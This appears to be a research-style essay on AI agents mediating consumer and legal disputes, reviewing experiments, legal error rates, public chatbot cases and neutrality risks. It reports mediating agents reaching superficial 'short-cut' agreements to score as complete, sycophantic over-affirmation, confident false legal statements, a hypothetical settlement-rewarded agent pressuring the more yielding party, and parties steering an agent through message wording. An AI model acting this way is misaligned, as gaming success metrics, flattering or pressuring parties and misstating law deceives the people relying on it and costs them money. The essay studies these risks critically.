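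The sellers also learned only at the end which participants had been AI. Those with an AI mediator first spent a few minutes in a waiting room, as if a person were about to join. If a platform labels its agent as an AI, as LLMediator's designers propose, parties might trust the same messages less, or perhaps more.

### Tests with simulated parties

Because experiments with people are slow and expensive, many researchers have language models play the disputing parties as well. Yun and colleagues ran 4,800 mediations this way, using 40 disputes based on real conflicts. They kept only disputes that the parties had failed to settle three times without a mediator. The best of their eight models closed about a third of the gap between the parties' level of agreement without a mediator and full agreement.

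On average, the models closed 41.3% of the gap in purchase disputes but only 19.0% in legal disputes. The jersey dispute belongs to the category in which the models did best, so results from it may overstate how well they handle other disputes. Even in purchase disputes, one small model left the parties further apart than they were without a mediator. Larger models may do better, since the two commercial models tested were both small versions.

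Liu and colleagues simulated negotiations with more than two parties and also found modest gains. In their hardest setting, a mediator designed around social skills raised consensus by 10.65%, compared with 7.01% for a generic one.

These scores reward agreement, but an agent can reach agreement without resolving the whole dispute. Wei and colleagues trained a mediator partly by rewarding it when another model judged that the mediation was complete. The mediator succeeded in 91% of its test disputes, more than any other model they tried. But the researchers also noticed that mediating agents sometimes ended a dispute with a superficial agreement that left some of the parties' claims unaddressed, which they call "short-cut resolution".

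In the camera dispute, the agent might get John to apologise and Jane to accept the apology, then record the case as settled with no decision on the refund. In a simulation, this only makes the success rate misleading. But if a live agent drafted a settlement that ended all of Jane's claims, she could lose her money.

Models often grade the mediation too. To test mediation in online quarrels, *From Moderation to Mediation* (2025) has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 each propose criteria for good mediation. GPT-4.1 then merges these into one list, which a model uses to judge the messages. Scoring thousands of messages this way is cheap, but if the judge makes the same legal error as the mediator, it will give the message a high mark.

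### From "better than a novice" to "safe without review"

Writing a message and checking one are different jobs, so people's preference for the model's messages over a human's doesn't show that human review is useless. A person who writes clumsy messages can still notice that a draft blames one side or answers a question that nobody asked. To find out whether review is worthwhile, researchers would have to compare a model alone with a model whose drafts a person checks, which none of the three papers did.

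Preference rates also reflect a model's typical messages, but safety depends on its worst ones. A model could win 84 out of 100 comparisons and still falsely tell one party that the deadline for her claim has passed.

Professional mediators would be a harder test than these novices, who did not clearly help parties settle. In the 98 three-way disputes, the parties settled 81% of the time when the novice wrote at least once and 77% when the novice stayed silent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the live test, disputes with a human mediator failed slightly more often than those with none. Bergen and Kraus compared an AI with professional mediators and found broadly similar results, but their system only prepared people for mediation, and they measured how prepared participants said they felt.

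Supporters of autonomous agents can fairly reply that nobody would have hired a professional mediator over a 300-dollar camera. The comparison is then between an AI mediator and no mediator. In the live test, sellers' negative emotion fell significantly with the AI mediator but not without one, and there was no significant effect on whether the parties settled.

Larger stakes could change how people behave, though it is hard to know in which direction. The players in these experiments could gain at most $3 from a good settlement, while the average settled dispute in the PARLe survey was worth CAD 1,005. People with that much at stake have more reason to mislead the mediator, ask what a court would decide, and keep pressing until they get an answer. They also have more reason to read carefully or ask a friend before accepting an offer, which would catch some of the agent's errors.

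The biggest gap is legal content. In the jersey dispute, a player who walks away gets 70 cents or nothing, regardless of who is right. In a real dispute, a buyer who walks away still has a legal claim, and its value depends on the law. A false statement of law harms the buyer by making that claim look worthless, so that they accept too little. An experiment can't measure this harm if the law has no effect on what players get when they walk away.

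In *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the relevant law an AI mediator cited. They simulated mediations of 330 real civil disputes from China, for which experts had listed the relevant legal provisions, about three per dispute. With DeepSeek-V3 in every role, all the simulated parties accepted the final solution in 82% of the disputes, but the mediator's proposals cited only 30% of the provisions the experts had listed. When the mediator could search a legal database, this rose to 36% at best.

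A mediator may have good reasons not to cite every relevant law, and omitting a provision is different from misstating it. The solutions also seem to have been mostly lawful. For 20 of the disputes, Chen and colleagues had legal experts compare the simulated mediation with a version written by other experts. The reviewers saw no difference in the legality of the solution in 19 disputes and preferred the human version in one. But a lawful settlement can still give a party much less than a court would have, and a party who doesn't know about the provision that entitles her to more will probably accept it.

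## How an agent can misstate the law, and what that costs a party

A party can judge a settlement offer only if she knows roughly what she would be giving up. The risk that an agent will mislead her depends on what kinds of errors it makes and how often.

### Kinds of error

Here is how each kind of error might look in the dispute over the broken camera, in which John is a private seller.

| Error | Example | What someone needs to catch it |
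|---|---|---|
| Invented rule | "Buyers must report postal damage within 48 hours", where no such rule exists | A search of the law |
| Law of another place | A German rule applied to a sale in Quebec | The parties' locations |
| Repealed law | A refund period that the legislature has since changed | The current text |
| Correct rule, wrong facts | Duties that apply only to businesses, applied to John | The rule and the facts of the sale |
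| Omission | A list of Jane's options that leaves out the deadline for going to court | A full list of her rights |
| False confidence | "You would almost certainly lose in court" | A realistic estimate of the odds |

Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, asked GPT-5.5 Pro about someone who shouted "I resign" at a manager and walked out. The question didn't mention a place, but the answer began with the stated assumption that the person was in California, so a reader in Ohio could discount it. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) includes a worse example, in which a tenant without heating is given a single deadline but not told where it applies.

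Beagle+, a chatbot run by the People's Law School in British Columbia, at first repeated the belief that private car sales are always final. That belief is common in the province but wrong, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice*. John could easily believe the same about camera sales, and if an agent agreed with him, that one answer would end Jane's claim.

Omissions are the hardest errors to notice because they leave no sentence to check. A lawyer, a second model or the other party can compare a false statement with the law. But if the agent lists three things Jane can do and leaves out the deadline for filing a claim, every sentence in its message may be true. John may know the deadline, but he has no reason to mention it. Accuracy tests can also miss omissions. Das and colleagues, for example, count the unsupported claims in an answer, so an answer that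 never mentions a deadline can get a perfect score.

Leaving out part of the law misleads a party when the message looks complete, as a list headed "your options" does. A mediator who only asks questions hasn't promised a full account of the law, so their silence about it isn't an error.

Many omissions probably happen because the agent didn't ask a necessary question. Escher and colleagues had four lawyers review chatbot transcripts in their own fields, such as immigration and personal injury. The reviewers pointed to the chatbots' failure to ask for essential facts, whereas lawyers usually worry about invented court cases. For example, an agent can't warn Jane that her time is nearly up if it doesn't know when the camera arrived.

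### Information, advice and evaluation

Operators often try to reduce the risk by limiting an agent to legal information. In the United States, as Escher and colleagues explain, anyone may describe the law in general, but only a licensed lawyer may apply it to a particular person's situation. Mediators may also evaluate a case, giving both sides an opinion on its strength or on what a court would do. Some do this routinely, while others refuse because it can make them look partial.

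If the agent posts "sellers usually bear the risk of damage in transit" right after John, the seller, asks why he should be liable, both parties will read it as an opinion that John should pay. Although the sentence names nobody and recommends nothing, its placement makes it an evaluation rather than general information.

The sentence may also be wrong about John. In the European Union, a business that sells to a consumer generally bears the risk until the consumer has the goods. In Germany, a private seller who posts an item at the buyer's request generally passes the risk to the buyer on handing the parcel to the carrier. In the United States, the answer often depends on whether the seller agreed to deliver to a particular place or only to ship. So the sentence holds for most online shops in Europe but not for many private sellers in Germany. Even if John is a private seller in Germany,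 he might be liable if he packed the camera badly. To answer his question properly, the agent would need to know the country, whether John sells as a business, what he and the buyer agreed about shipping, and how he packed the camera.

Other sentences are just as hard to classify. "Many buyers in this situation accept a partial refund" contains no law, but Jane may well take it as advice. "A court would probably split the loss" is an evaluation when sent to both parties, but close to advice when sent to Jane privately. "Have you checked how long you have to go to court?" may be the most useful sentence of all, because it alerts Jane to the deadline without stating one that could be wrong. But the reminder helps only her, so a strict neutral might hesitate to send it.

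A mediating agent is likely to tend towards evaluation. Tan and colleagues used a Canadian list of interventions, and one of the three types GPT-4o chose most often was helping the parties to evaluate their alternatives to settlement realistically. An agent could do this by asking Jane what she would do without a settlement, or by telling her that she would lose in court.

Escher and colleagues measured how often chatbots apply the law to a user's case. They took 65 American court decisions that found someone had practised law without a licence, turned each into a first-person story with three follow-up requests, and gave these to 23 models released between 2023 and 2026. An automatic classifier judged that 58.4% of the 26,910 responses did what only a lawyer may do. The researchers wrote the requests to provoke such responses, so the share in ordinary conversations is probably lower.

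Newer models gave more legal advice and less often suggested seeing a lawyer. Claude Haiku 4.5, from 2025, gave far less advice than Claude Fable 5, from 2026. Between the two releases, their developer, Anthropic, removed a restriction on legal advice from the document that sets out how its models should behave. An operator that wants its agent to give legal information but not advice may therefore have to restrict a model whose developer wants it to do more.

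The audit's count doesn't show that the advice was wrong, because the line between information and advice determines who may make a statement, not whether it is true. Correct advice about her own case would help Jane more than general information that she misapplies. Whether the message is false or misleading in her situation matters more to her than whether it counts as advice, and general information can also be false or misleading.

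### How often models get the law wrong

Published error rates come from tasks that only partly resemble a mediator's, and they vary greatly with the task and the questions asked. Das and colleagues found an 8% error rate for GPT-5 with keyword search on Luxembourg's civil code. When a legal expert wrote 71 new questions, the system made an unsupported claim in 34% of its answers. On European data protection law, the rate rose only from 20% to 23%.

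The 8% figure was doubtful in any case, because Das and colleagues also report that 17% of the same answers contained a claim that contradicted the evidence. They define contradicted claims as one kind of unsupported claim, so the share of answers with an unsupported claim should be at least 17%.

The same system did much better on questions meant to represent ordinary citizens. None of its 20 answers on data protection contained an unsupported claim, and only one of its 35 answers on the civil code did. This is encouraging, but the questions were short and tidy, such as one about the age at which a child's consent becomes valid. Jane is more likely to write a long, angry message about the holiday she needed the camera for, and to mention partway through that the box was already open when it arrived.

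In *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, Lou and Shin (2026) argue that most legal benchmarks show models at their best because someone with legal training has already picked out the relevant facts and put them in order. To show the effect, they added either typing errors or irrelevant sentences describing beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. The accuracy of three small OpenAI models generally fell. The experiment is small and the models are weak by 2026 standards, so newer ones may well cope with typos and scenery.

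Missing facts are harder to fix. If Jane leaves out who arranged the shipping, even a perfect model has to ask or guess. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study in which models filled in missing details without saying so and answered 41% of the time. They also cite evidence that training a model to reason better can make it less likely to withhold an answer when it lacks information. That would be a drawback in a mediating agent, because disputes often involve facts that one side hasn't mentioned.

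Refusing to answer isn't a good solution either. *Legal Warrant* treats a legal statement as a failure when the available sources don't justify it, but it also marks down a refusal when a justified answer exists. In the heating example, the recommended response tells the tenant what she needs to find out before she can know her deadline, which depends on the jurisdiction, the lease, the date of notice and the forum.

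Models seem to be less reliable on court decisions than on statutes. *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026) reports that 66.9% of the models' references to precedents were false, compared with 14.8% of those to legislation. Every model tested had a lower error rate when given the text of the law, which is some evidence that retrieval helps. However, a bar exam rewards long answers with many references, while a mediator's message may not need any.

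Even with the right documents, the models' answers in *CanLegalRAGBench*, the test on Canadian case law, were only 58 to 63% accurate. Their errors included misapplying legal tests and confusing the general law with the law of one case. The estimated hallucination rate ranges from 8 to 29% because many claims that were missing from the documents turned out to be valid background.

For *Can you trust AI?*, the British consumer organisation Which? asked six AI tools 40 everyday questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights. It gave Meta AI 55 out of 100, ChatGPT 64 and Gemini 69. These scores combine accuracy with clarity, usefulness and other qualities, so ChatGPT's 64 doesn't mean that 36% of its answers were wrong.

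The most optimistic figures come from operators. Beagle+ was 70% accurate in trials with GPT-3.5 and 90% with GPT-4, and reached 99% after its team improved the retrieval, filtered the responses and added legal oversight. The team measured this accuracy itself, and even at 99%, one answer in every hundred is wrong. But the rise from 90% to 99% came mostly from work on the system around the model, which any operator could copy.

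Older studies found far higher rates. In 2024, researchers reported that GPT-4 hallucinated in 58% of its answers to questions about American federal court cases, and Llama 2 in 88%. Nobody should now use either model to answer disputing parties, and the figures are weak evidence of how often current models hallucinate.

For a simple question about a clear statute, an agent with a good source may be wrong only a few percent of the time. An error rate near one third is more plausible when the question contains a mistaken assumption. GPT-5 with keyword search made an unsupported claim in 31 to 32% of its answers to an expert's questions of that type. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and its successors may do better.

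These rates are weak evidence of how often an agent uses repealed law or the law of another place. Das and colleagues used a main benchmark of 317 questions, only three of which depended on a particular jurisdiction or date, and they left those three out when they compared types of question.

### New York's MyCity chatbot

In autumn 2023, New York City released a chatbot on its MyCity website to help business owners check city rules. The following March, two newsrooms, The Markup and THE CITY, published their tests of it. The Markup's *NYC's AI Chatbot Tells Businesses to Break the Law* (2024) reports that the chatbot said employers can take a cut of their workers' tips, and that a restaurant may refuse cash because no regulation in the city requires businesses to accept it. The city council had passed a law in 2020 requiring businesses to accept cash.

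The answer about cash is particularly hard for a layperson to check. A restaurant owner who reads that no rule exists has no cited rule to look up and will probably stop searching.

The city kept the chatbot online (Offenhartz, *New York City's AI chatbot*, Associated Press, 2024; The Markup, *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active*, 2024). Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged that it had problems and said it needed real-world experience to improve. The city added a warning not to treat the chatbot's responses as legal or professional advice, corrected some answers, and seems to have narrowed the range of questions the chatbot would accept. The warning may have helped the city, but it was of little use to people trying to learn the rules.

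Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, targeted the chatbot in January 2026 as he looked for ways to close a $12 billion budget gap. He called it "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. An update to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) records that the city had taken it down by 4 February, 22 months after the first reports. A member of Mamdani's transition team had seen the newsrooms' articles and proposed the chatbot as a possible saving, so its wrong answers contributed to the shutdown, but only once the city needed money.

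Business owners who doubted an answer from MyCity could ask a lawyer before acting on it. A party considering an offer while the opponent waits for a reply has less time to do that, and is less likely to pay for legal advice when the dispute is over a $300 camera.

### Alaska's probate assistant

The Alaska Court System was more cautious with the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), a chatbot it released in January 2026 for people handling a dead relative's estate. AVA covers only Alaska probate, the court process for distributing the estate. It draws on the court's self-help pages and links each answer to the pages it used. The Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* warns users that AVA can make mistakes and that they should check those pages. It states that AVA cannot give legal advice, tell people what to do in their case or predict the outcome.

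An assistant that answers only from pages on one state's law is much less likely to apply another state's law, and it won't rely on repealed law as long as someone keeps the pages up to date. It can still misread a page or leave out something the user needed.

The court built AVA with LawDroid, a legal technology company. Staff wrote 91 questions that users might ask, put each to AVA, and judged whether the answers were accurate and clear. LawDroid then revised the system, and the team tested it again. In early rounds, AVA inferred incorrect legal principles. *Chatbots for justice* (Runyon, 2025) also mentions inconsistent responses. In response, the team vetted all the source material and rewrote it as question-and-answer pairs.

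After several rounds, the team cut the list from 91 questions to 15 for continued checks, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). Fifteen questions are enough to notice that an update has broken something, but too few to measure accuracy. An agent that answers all 15 correctly could still have an error rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. A perfect score on all 91 would lower that limit to about 3%.

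Runyon recommends that a court planning such a chatbot set aside at least 30% of one employee's time for building and reviewing the content, and 30% of another's for technical development. AVA writes its answers from material that people have approved, though no one approves the answers themselves before users see them.

AVA also asks for missing facts. Before answering "Do I need to go to court?", it asks about the type of probate, the value of the estate and the documents, as the lawyers in Escher and colleagues' audit wanted chatbots to do. But an answer that depends on the estate's value comes close to applying the law to one person's case, which the court's page rules out. This makes it hard for an agent to avoid omissions without giving something that resembles advice.

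AVA serves one user at a time, with no opposing party, and covers a single procedure. A refund dispute may involve the laws of two places and facts the parties disagree about, so an operator would need to prepare far more material to reach the same level of control.

*A Summer of Site Visits* (Frank, 2026) describes the Litigant Portal, a newer tool that the non-profit Free Law Project is developing with courts in Ohio, Arizona and North Dakota. Users can avoid generated text by clicking through a fixed series of steps, or they can ask an AI assistant built on the same court-provided content. The fixed steps can also contain mistakes, but a court expert can read every sentence in them before any user does.

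### What an error costs

Suppose a customer claims $1,000 from a repair shop. She has a 70% chance of winning the full amount in court and would otherwise get nothing. Going to court costs her $100 whether she wins or loses. Her walk-away value, which is what she can expect without a settlement, is her chance of winning, *p*, multiplied by the claim, *C*, minus her costs, *k*:

*pC* − *k* = 0.7 × $1,000 − $100 = $600.

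If the agent tells her that her chance of winning is only 30%, and she believes it, she will put her walk-away value at $200. An offer of $250 then looks like a gain of $50, but she actually gives up $350 by accepting it.

Even if she only half believes the agent and assumes a 50% chance, her walk-away value falls to $400, and she may accept far too little.

The false statement also changes what the shop will offer. If the shop also faces $100 in costs, it can expect to lose $800 by going to court, so any settlement between $600 and $800 is better for both sides than a trial. If both read in a shared chat that the customer's chance is 30%, and believe it, the shop will pay at most $400 and the customer will accept as little as $200. Any settlement in this new range is worse for her than going to court. If they settle at the midpoint, she gets $300 instead of $700, so the error moves $400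 from her to the shop even though the agent sent both sides the same message.

An agent that instead overstates the customer's chance of winning can prevent a settlement. If she believes her chance is 95%, she will refuse anything below $850, while a shop that knows the true odds will pay no more than $800. They will then go to court and spend $200 between them on a dispute they could have settled.

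An operator that judges its agent by its settlement rate would notice if the agent overstated the customer's chances, because that prevents settlements, but not if it understated them. A customer who underestimates her chances will accept offers that she should refuse, which raises the settlement rate, so the agent that costs her $350 would look more successful than one that told her the truth.

An agent that fails to mention a deadline can cost a party even more. Once the time limit for her claim has passed, the customer's walk-away value drops from $600 to zero, and the shop no longer has any financial reason to settle. Only some legal systems pause the time limit during mediation. Mediated settlements on PARLe take 67 days on average, which is long enough for a short deadline to pass.

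These figures assume that the customer cares only about the average outcome. Someone who needs the money this month or dreads going to court may sensibly take less than $600, but she should make that choice knowing that her claim is strong.

### Undoing a signed settlement

A settlement is a contract meant to end a dispute, so courts are reluctant to reopen it just because one party later learns that her case was stronger than she thought. The grounds for setting a settlement aside vary by country but usually include fraud, threats and some kinds of mistake. Many common-law systems add misrepresentation by the other party, undue influence, and terms so unfair that a court will not enforce them.

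A mistake about the law is often a weak ground for undoing a settlement. Under Quebec's Civil Code, an error of law is not a reason to annul a settlement, though a party can still rely on the other grounds that apply to contracts in general. If Jane settled for $50 in Quebec because the agent had misstated the law, her mistake alone would not release her from the settlement.

Her position is harder because the false statement came from a neutral. If John had lied to her, she could accuse him of fraud or misrepresentation, but he may have believed the statement too. Her case would be stronger if she could show that he knew it was false and took advantage of it. She would need evidence for that, and the operator holds the log. Rules that keep mediation confidential may also prevent her from using the messages in court.

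The sums are often too small to justify trying to set a settlement aside. Suppose the customer who took $250 from the repair shop has an even chance of succeeding, and that trying would cost her $200. If she succeeds, she has to return the $250 and gets back a claim worth $600, a gain of $350. An even chance of that gain is worth $175, less than the cost of trying. She would be right to leave the settlement alone, even though it rests on a false statement.

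### Human mediators make mistakes too

People also state the law without qualification when they may be wrong, as the human mediator did in the photograph dispute in Tan and colleagues' paper. An agent that makes mistakes can still be better than the available alternative.

The difference is partly scale. PARLe had 17 mediators and received 246 requests for mediation in ten months, or about 14 files per mediator. A mediator who wrongly believed that private sales are always final could mislead the parties in some of her 14 files. An agent that replaced all 17 could repeat the mistake in every file where the question came up.

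The agent might still do less harm in total. If, for illustration, the mediators misstated the law in 5% of disputes and the agent in 2%, the mediators' errors would affect about 12 of the 246 files and the agent's about five. However, the mediators' errors would probably vary and hurt both buyers and sellers, while the agent's might all be the same error and hurt only people who had bought from a private seller.

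Repetition also makes errors easier to correct. Once the makers of Beagle+ had found its error about car sales, they could fix it for every later user, whereas correcting 17 mediators means training each of them. But someone has to notice the error and act on it. Journalists found the errors in New York's chatbot, and the city still kept it running for almost two years.

Parties may also find it harder to doubt an agent than a human mediator. A mediator who isn't sure about a rule can hesitate or offer to check, while a model often writes false and true statements with the same fluency. Putting the agent on an official website or calling it a "neutral" also makes its messages more credible. Lou and Shin suspect that people are most likely to trust a wrong answer when it confirms what they already believe about the law. If John thinks that private sales are final, he is unlikely to question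 an agent that agrees with him.

Some parties will check what the agent tells them, perhaps with another chatbot. *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* (Hilborne, 2026) reports on a survey by the British legal charity JUSTICE and the Administrative Fairness Lab. Of 1,428 people who had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, about a sixth had used a chatbot, most often to ask about their rights and options. Only 6% had used a chatbot as their sole source of help. A second source gives a party some chance of catching an error, though a second chatbot may well make the same mistake.

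The survey also supports a good argument for autonomous agents. Some parties will get their law from a chatbot whatever the platform does, and that chatbot will have only one side's account. The JUSTICE researchers add that training chatbots to be friendly and validating may make them more likely to reinforce false beliefs. An agent that relies on vetted local sources, as AVA does, could leave such parties better informed. The argument is much weaker for an agent like LLMediator's, which has no legal texts. Its answers would be much the same as an ordinary chatbot's, but they would carry the authority of a neutral.

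## Neutrality, pressure and confidential information

An agent that never misstates the law can still cost a party money. In a dispute between John and Jane, for example, a lawyer who checked each sentence the agent wrote would find nothing to correct, even if it asked only Jane for proof, described John's offer favorably, and kept returning to the same figure until she accepted.

### What a neutral owes the parties

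Neutrality means treating the parties equally and having no stake in the result. A mediator who is John's cousin has a stake in his dispute with Jane, even if her conduct is faultless. Equal treatment doesn't require identical messages. If Jane is writing in her second language and doesn't understand a proposal, the mediator can explain it to her again without favouring her.

Self-determination is the rule that the agreement must be the parties' own, so they have to understand the terms and be free to refuse them. A strictly neutral mediator can still break this rule, for instance by wearing both sides down until they sign.

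An AI agent's operator writes its prompt and has interests of its own, even though the agent may look more neutral than any person because it has no family or financial ties. A marketplace that earns its money from merchants' fees wants to keep its merchants, and a platform that advertises its settlement rate wants settlements. Human mediators can also have a stake in the outcome. In the three-way disputes that Hale and colleagues collected, the novice mediators could earn a bonus of up to $3 for encouraging the two sides to settle. PARLe's flat fee per file gives its mediators less reason to push for a settlement.

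### Taking sides without a false word

Here are four choices the agent has to make in the camera dispute. Everything in the table could be true or reasonable.

| Choice | Version that helps John | Version that helps Jane |
|---|---|---|
| How to describe an offer of $150 | "John is willing to give back half the price" | "John would keep half the price of a broken camera" |
| Which figure to propose first | $100 | $200 |
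| Whom to question | Asks Jane for photos of the damage | Asks John how he packed the camera |
| Whom to affirm | "It makes sense that you relied on the postal service" | "Anyone would be upset to receive a broken camera" |

The first figure matters because negotiators tend to stay close to it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Suppose John and Jane would have settled at $150 by themselves, but they move halfway towards the agent's opening figure. They then settle at $125 if the agent proposes $100, or at $175 if it proposes $200.

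An agent's questions can favor one party even though they make no claims. If the agent sends Jane six requests for evidence and John none, it has in effect told both of them whose story needs proving. Jane's answers also give John material to use against her.

A reader has to look at the whole conversation to notice a bias in whom the agent questions, whereas the remark about packaging in LLMediator's draft was visible in a single message.

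### Too much agreement

Models tend to agree with or affirm the person they are talking to, which researchers call sycophancy. Bergen and Kraus measured this in private talks that prepared one party for a negotiation.

The system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o. The prediction module estimates eleven things about the user, including priorities, emotional state and willingness to cooperate. The dialogue module uses these estimates to write replies and works through eight phases, from building rapport to closing. Its prompt allows it to ask questions but not to suggest outcomes. The critic module checks each draft, and the summary module turns the finished conversation into a report for a human mediator.

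In the first study, 38 students each played one of three roommates who disagreed about chores, quiet hours and guests. For eight to ten minutes, 20 of them talked to the AI and 18 to a professional mediator. The other two roommates were fictional and no negotiation followed, so the study couldn't show whether the students would reach better agreements.

Students' self-rated trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 on a five-point scale with the AI, and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a human. Both groups also became more confident of a good outcome for everyone. Only students with the AI mediator felt significantly more able to stay true to their principles, and only those with a human mediator felt significantly more confident about negotiating. Neither group felt significantly more ready to understand the other side.

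The AI affirmed the user in 36.6% of its messages, compared with 18.9% for the human mediators. The figures are based on affirming content that GPT-4o flagged in the transcripts, after a person removed the false alarms.

The students also rated how important each of the three issues was to them, before and after the talk. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with a human mediator. Bergen and Kraus take this as a sign that the AI's users were becoming more fixed in their positions. That is plausible, because someone who has just heard that her wish for quiet evenings is reasonable may be less willing to trade it away. But GPT-4o differs from a professional mediator in many ways besides affirmation, and any of them could have caused the gap in ratings.

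The groups may also have been smaller than 20 and 18. If each measure was a single question, twenty whole-number ratings can't average 3.47, although fifteen can. The averages in the human group fit eleven people rather than eighteen. With so few ratings, a few students could account for the change in importance.

For a second study, Bergen and Kraus rewrote the prompts so that the dialogue module had to limit its affirmation, challenge vague answers, raise the roommates' point of view, and ask how likely the user's hopes were to come true. The critic could now issue warnings and reject drafts on new grounds, such as validation without substance. With 22 new students, the share of affirming messages fell to 16.8%, slightly below the human rate. The critic rejected 22.2% of drafts, up from 2.6%, though the higher figure may include warnings.

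A fairly simple fix therefore seems to reduce sycophancy. It is unknown whether the fix also stops people from hardening their positions, because Bergen and Kraus report importance ratings only for the first study. Trust rose less this time, from 3.00 to 3.41, which was not significant (*p* = .21). An operator that judged its agent by user ratings might be tempted to restore the flattery.

In a real dispute, the agent would talk this way with each side separately. If it tells John that relying on the postal service was reasonable and tells Jane that wanting a full refund is reasonable, it treats them equally but may make it harder for them to agree. In a shared chat, the problem is instead that John also reads whatever the agent writes to comfort Jane.

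The critic in the first study performed poorly, approving nearly every draft, because each affirming message was acceptable by itself and only the total was excessive. Any agent that uses a second model as a checker could have the same problem. To check neutrality, software would have to keep running counts of what each party receives, such as questions, affirmations and repeated proposals. The operator could then read the conversations where the counts are uneven. Uneven counts aren't always a sign of unfairness, because if only Jane has seen the damage, most questions about it have to go to her.

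### Persuasion and over-reliance

Pressure threatens self-determination more when the agent is good at changing people's minds, and current models are very good at it in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated a British policy proposal, discussed it in a text chat with a persuader that was either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell them which it was.

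On a 100-point scale, the AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters did. The debaters had picked the topics, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and stood to win up to £1,000. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had chatted with the AI gave an average of 14.7 pence more than those who had chatted with professional fundraisers.

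The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching.

Participants were poor at detecting false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were also about as strongly linked to persuasion as true ones. This is a form of over-reliance, or trusting a system more than its accuracy justifies. The rise in trust that Bergen and Kraus measured may be another sign of it, since ten minutes of questions about chores gave the students little chance to learn whether the AI was reliable.

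These experiments were quite different from mediation. The AI had instructions to persuade, nobody else was in the chat to contradict it, and participants could lose at most a pound. Jane would probably think harder about $300. The results apply best to shuttle mediation, in which Jane would be alone with the agent.

When Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later, the effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. This does little to protect Jane in a dispute, because the agent only has to persuade her until she signs, and the contract still binds her if she changes her mind later.

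An operator could copy the researchers' remedy and cap the length and speed of the agent's messages. Bergen and Kraus's critic already had instructions to reject any reply longer than three sentences or about 320 characters, which is some 55 words, about the length of the slowed-down AI's messages. The slowed-down AI was still as persuasive as an elite debater, so a cap reduces the pressure without removing it.

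### An agent rewarded for settlements

If an operator trains its agent to maximise the share of disputes that settle, or keeps whichever version settles the most, the agent may work against one side, because the quickest way to a settlement is to press whoever gives way more easily. This can happen even though the reward doesn't depend on who wins and the agent therefore seems to have no stake in the result.

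Suppose Jane asks for $240 and John, the seller, offers $120. Each message urging flexibility lowers Jane's figure by $30 if sent to her, or raises John's by $10 if sent to him. If the agent urges both equally, they meet at $150 after six messages. If it urges only Jane, they settle at John's original offer of $120 after four. An agent trained on settlements could learn this faster, one-sided approach without any instruction to favour sellers.

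Equal pressure isn't obviously fair here either. It costs Jane $90 and John $30, because she yields more to the same message.

The party who yields may be the one who needs the money soon, dreads an argument or knows less about the subject. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, compared with 5.4). A merchant who handles refund claims every week will usually know more than a customer making her first claim.

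An agent can pressure a party without making threats, by presenting a single option where several exist, bringing back a proposal the party has already refused, or putting an "accept" button under each message. An operator that judges the agent by its settlement rate could weaken the incentive to apply this pressure by also counting how many parties regret their settlement a month later, or how many took far less than their walk-away value. Both are harder to measure than whether the parties signed, which is probably why settlement rates are so popular.

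### How a party writes

An agent may also treat people differently because of their gender, dialect or first language, all of which can show in a chat. Models learn from human writing and can pick up the prejudices in it. If an agent suggested slightly lower refunds to people who write in a regional dialect, no single conversation would reveal the pattern. The students in Bergen and Kraus's study all came from one institution and were too few to reveal such a difference.

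An operator can look for one by running the same dispute twice, changing only the buyer's name or way of writing, and comparing the agent's proposals. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of *δ* at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

7.84 × *σ*² / *δ*²

pairs of runs, where *σ* is the standard deviation of the difference within a pair. If *σ* is $40 and the operator wants to detect a bias of $10, it needs about 126 pairs. A model can get through those in an afternoon. A human mediator would recognise the dispute the second time, so in this respect a model is easier to audit than a person. The test finds only the biases that the operator thinks to look for, however, and it is hard to change someone's dialect without also changing what they seem to be saying.

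A party may also try to steer the agent through the wording of the messages it sends. The agent takes in the parties' messages along with its instructions, and wording that a human mediator would ignore may influence it. This weakens the other side's position even though nobody has offered a better argument or new evidence. Steering the agent is easier in a private session, where the other party can't object. A merchant with hundreds of disputes also has many more chances than a one-time buyer to learn what works.

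### Knowing both sides' limits

Mediators often talk to each party alone, in a private session or caucus, and normally promise to pass nothing on without permission. People say things there that they would not tell the other side. Suppose John admits he would pay up to $220, and Jane admits she would accept $150. The mediator now knows a deal is possible, perhaps at the midpoint of $185.

Private information can also reveal trades that benefit both parties. If John has a spare lens that is worth $40 to him and $90 to Jane, he could give her the lens and $120 in cash. This costs him $160 and gives her $210, so each is $25 better off than if he paid her $185 in cash. The mediators in Hale and Gratch's live test could see both sides' priorities, but Bergen and Kraus acknowledge that their agent, which talked to only one party, can't find such trades by itself.

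The same knowledge can hurt Jane. If John learns that she would take $150, he has no reason to offer $185, and she loses $35. The agent could reveal her limit without stating it, for example by telling John that "an offer of around $150 might go down well." Similarly, if John knows that the agent suggests only sums both sides could accept, he can infer from a proposal of $160 that Jane's limit is $160 or less.

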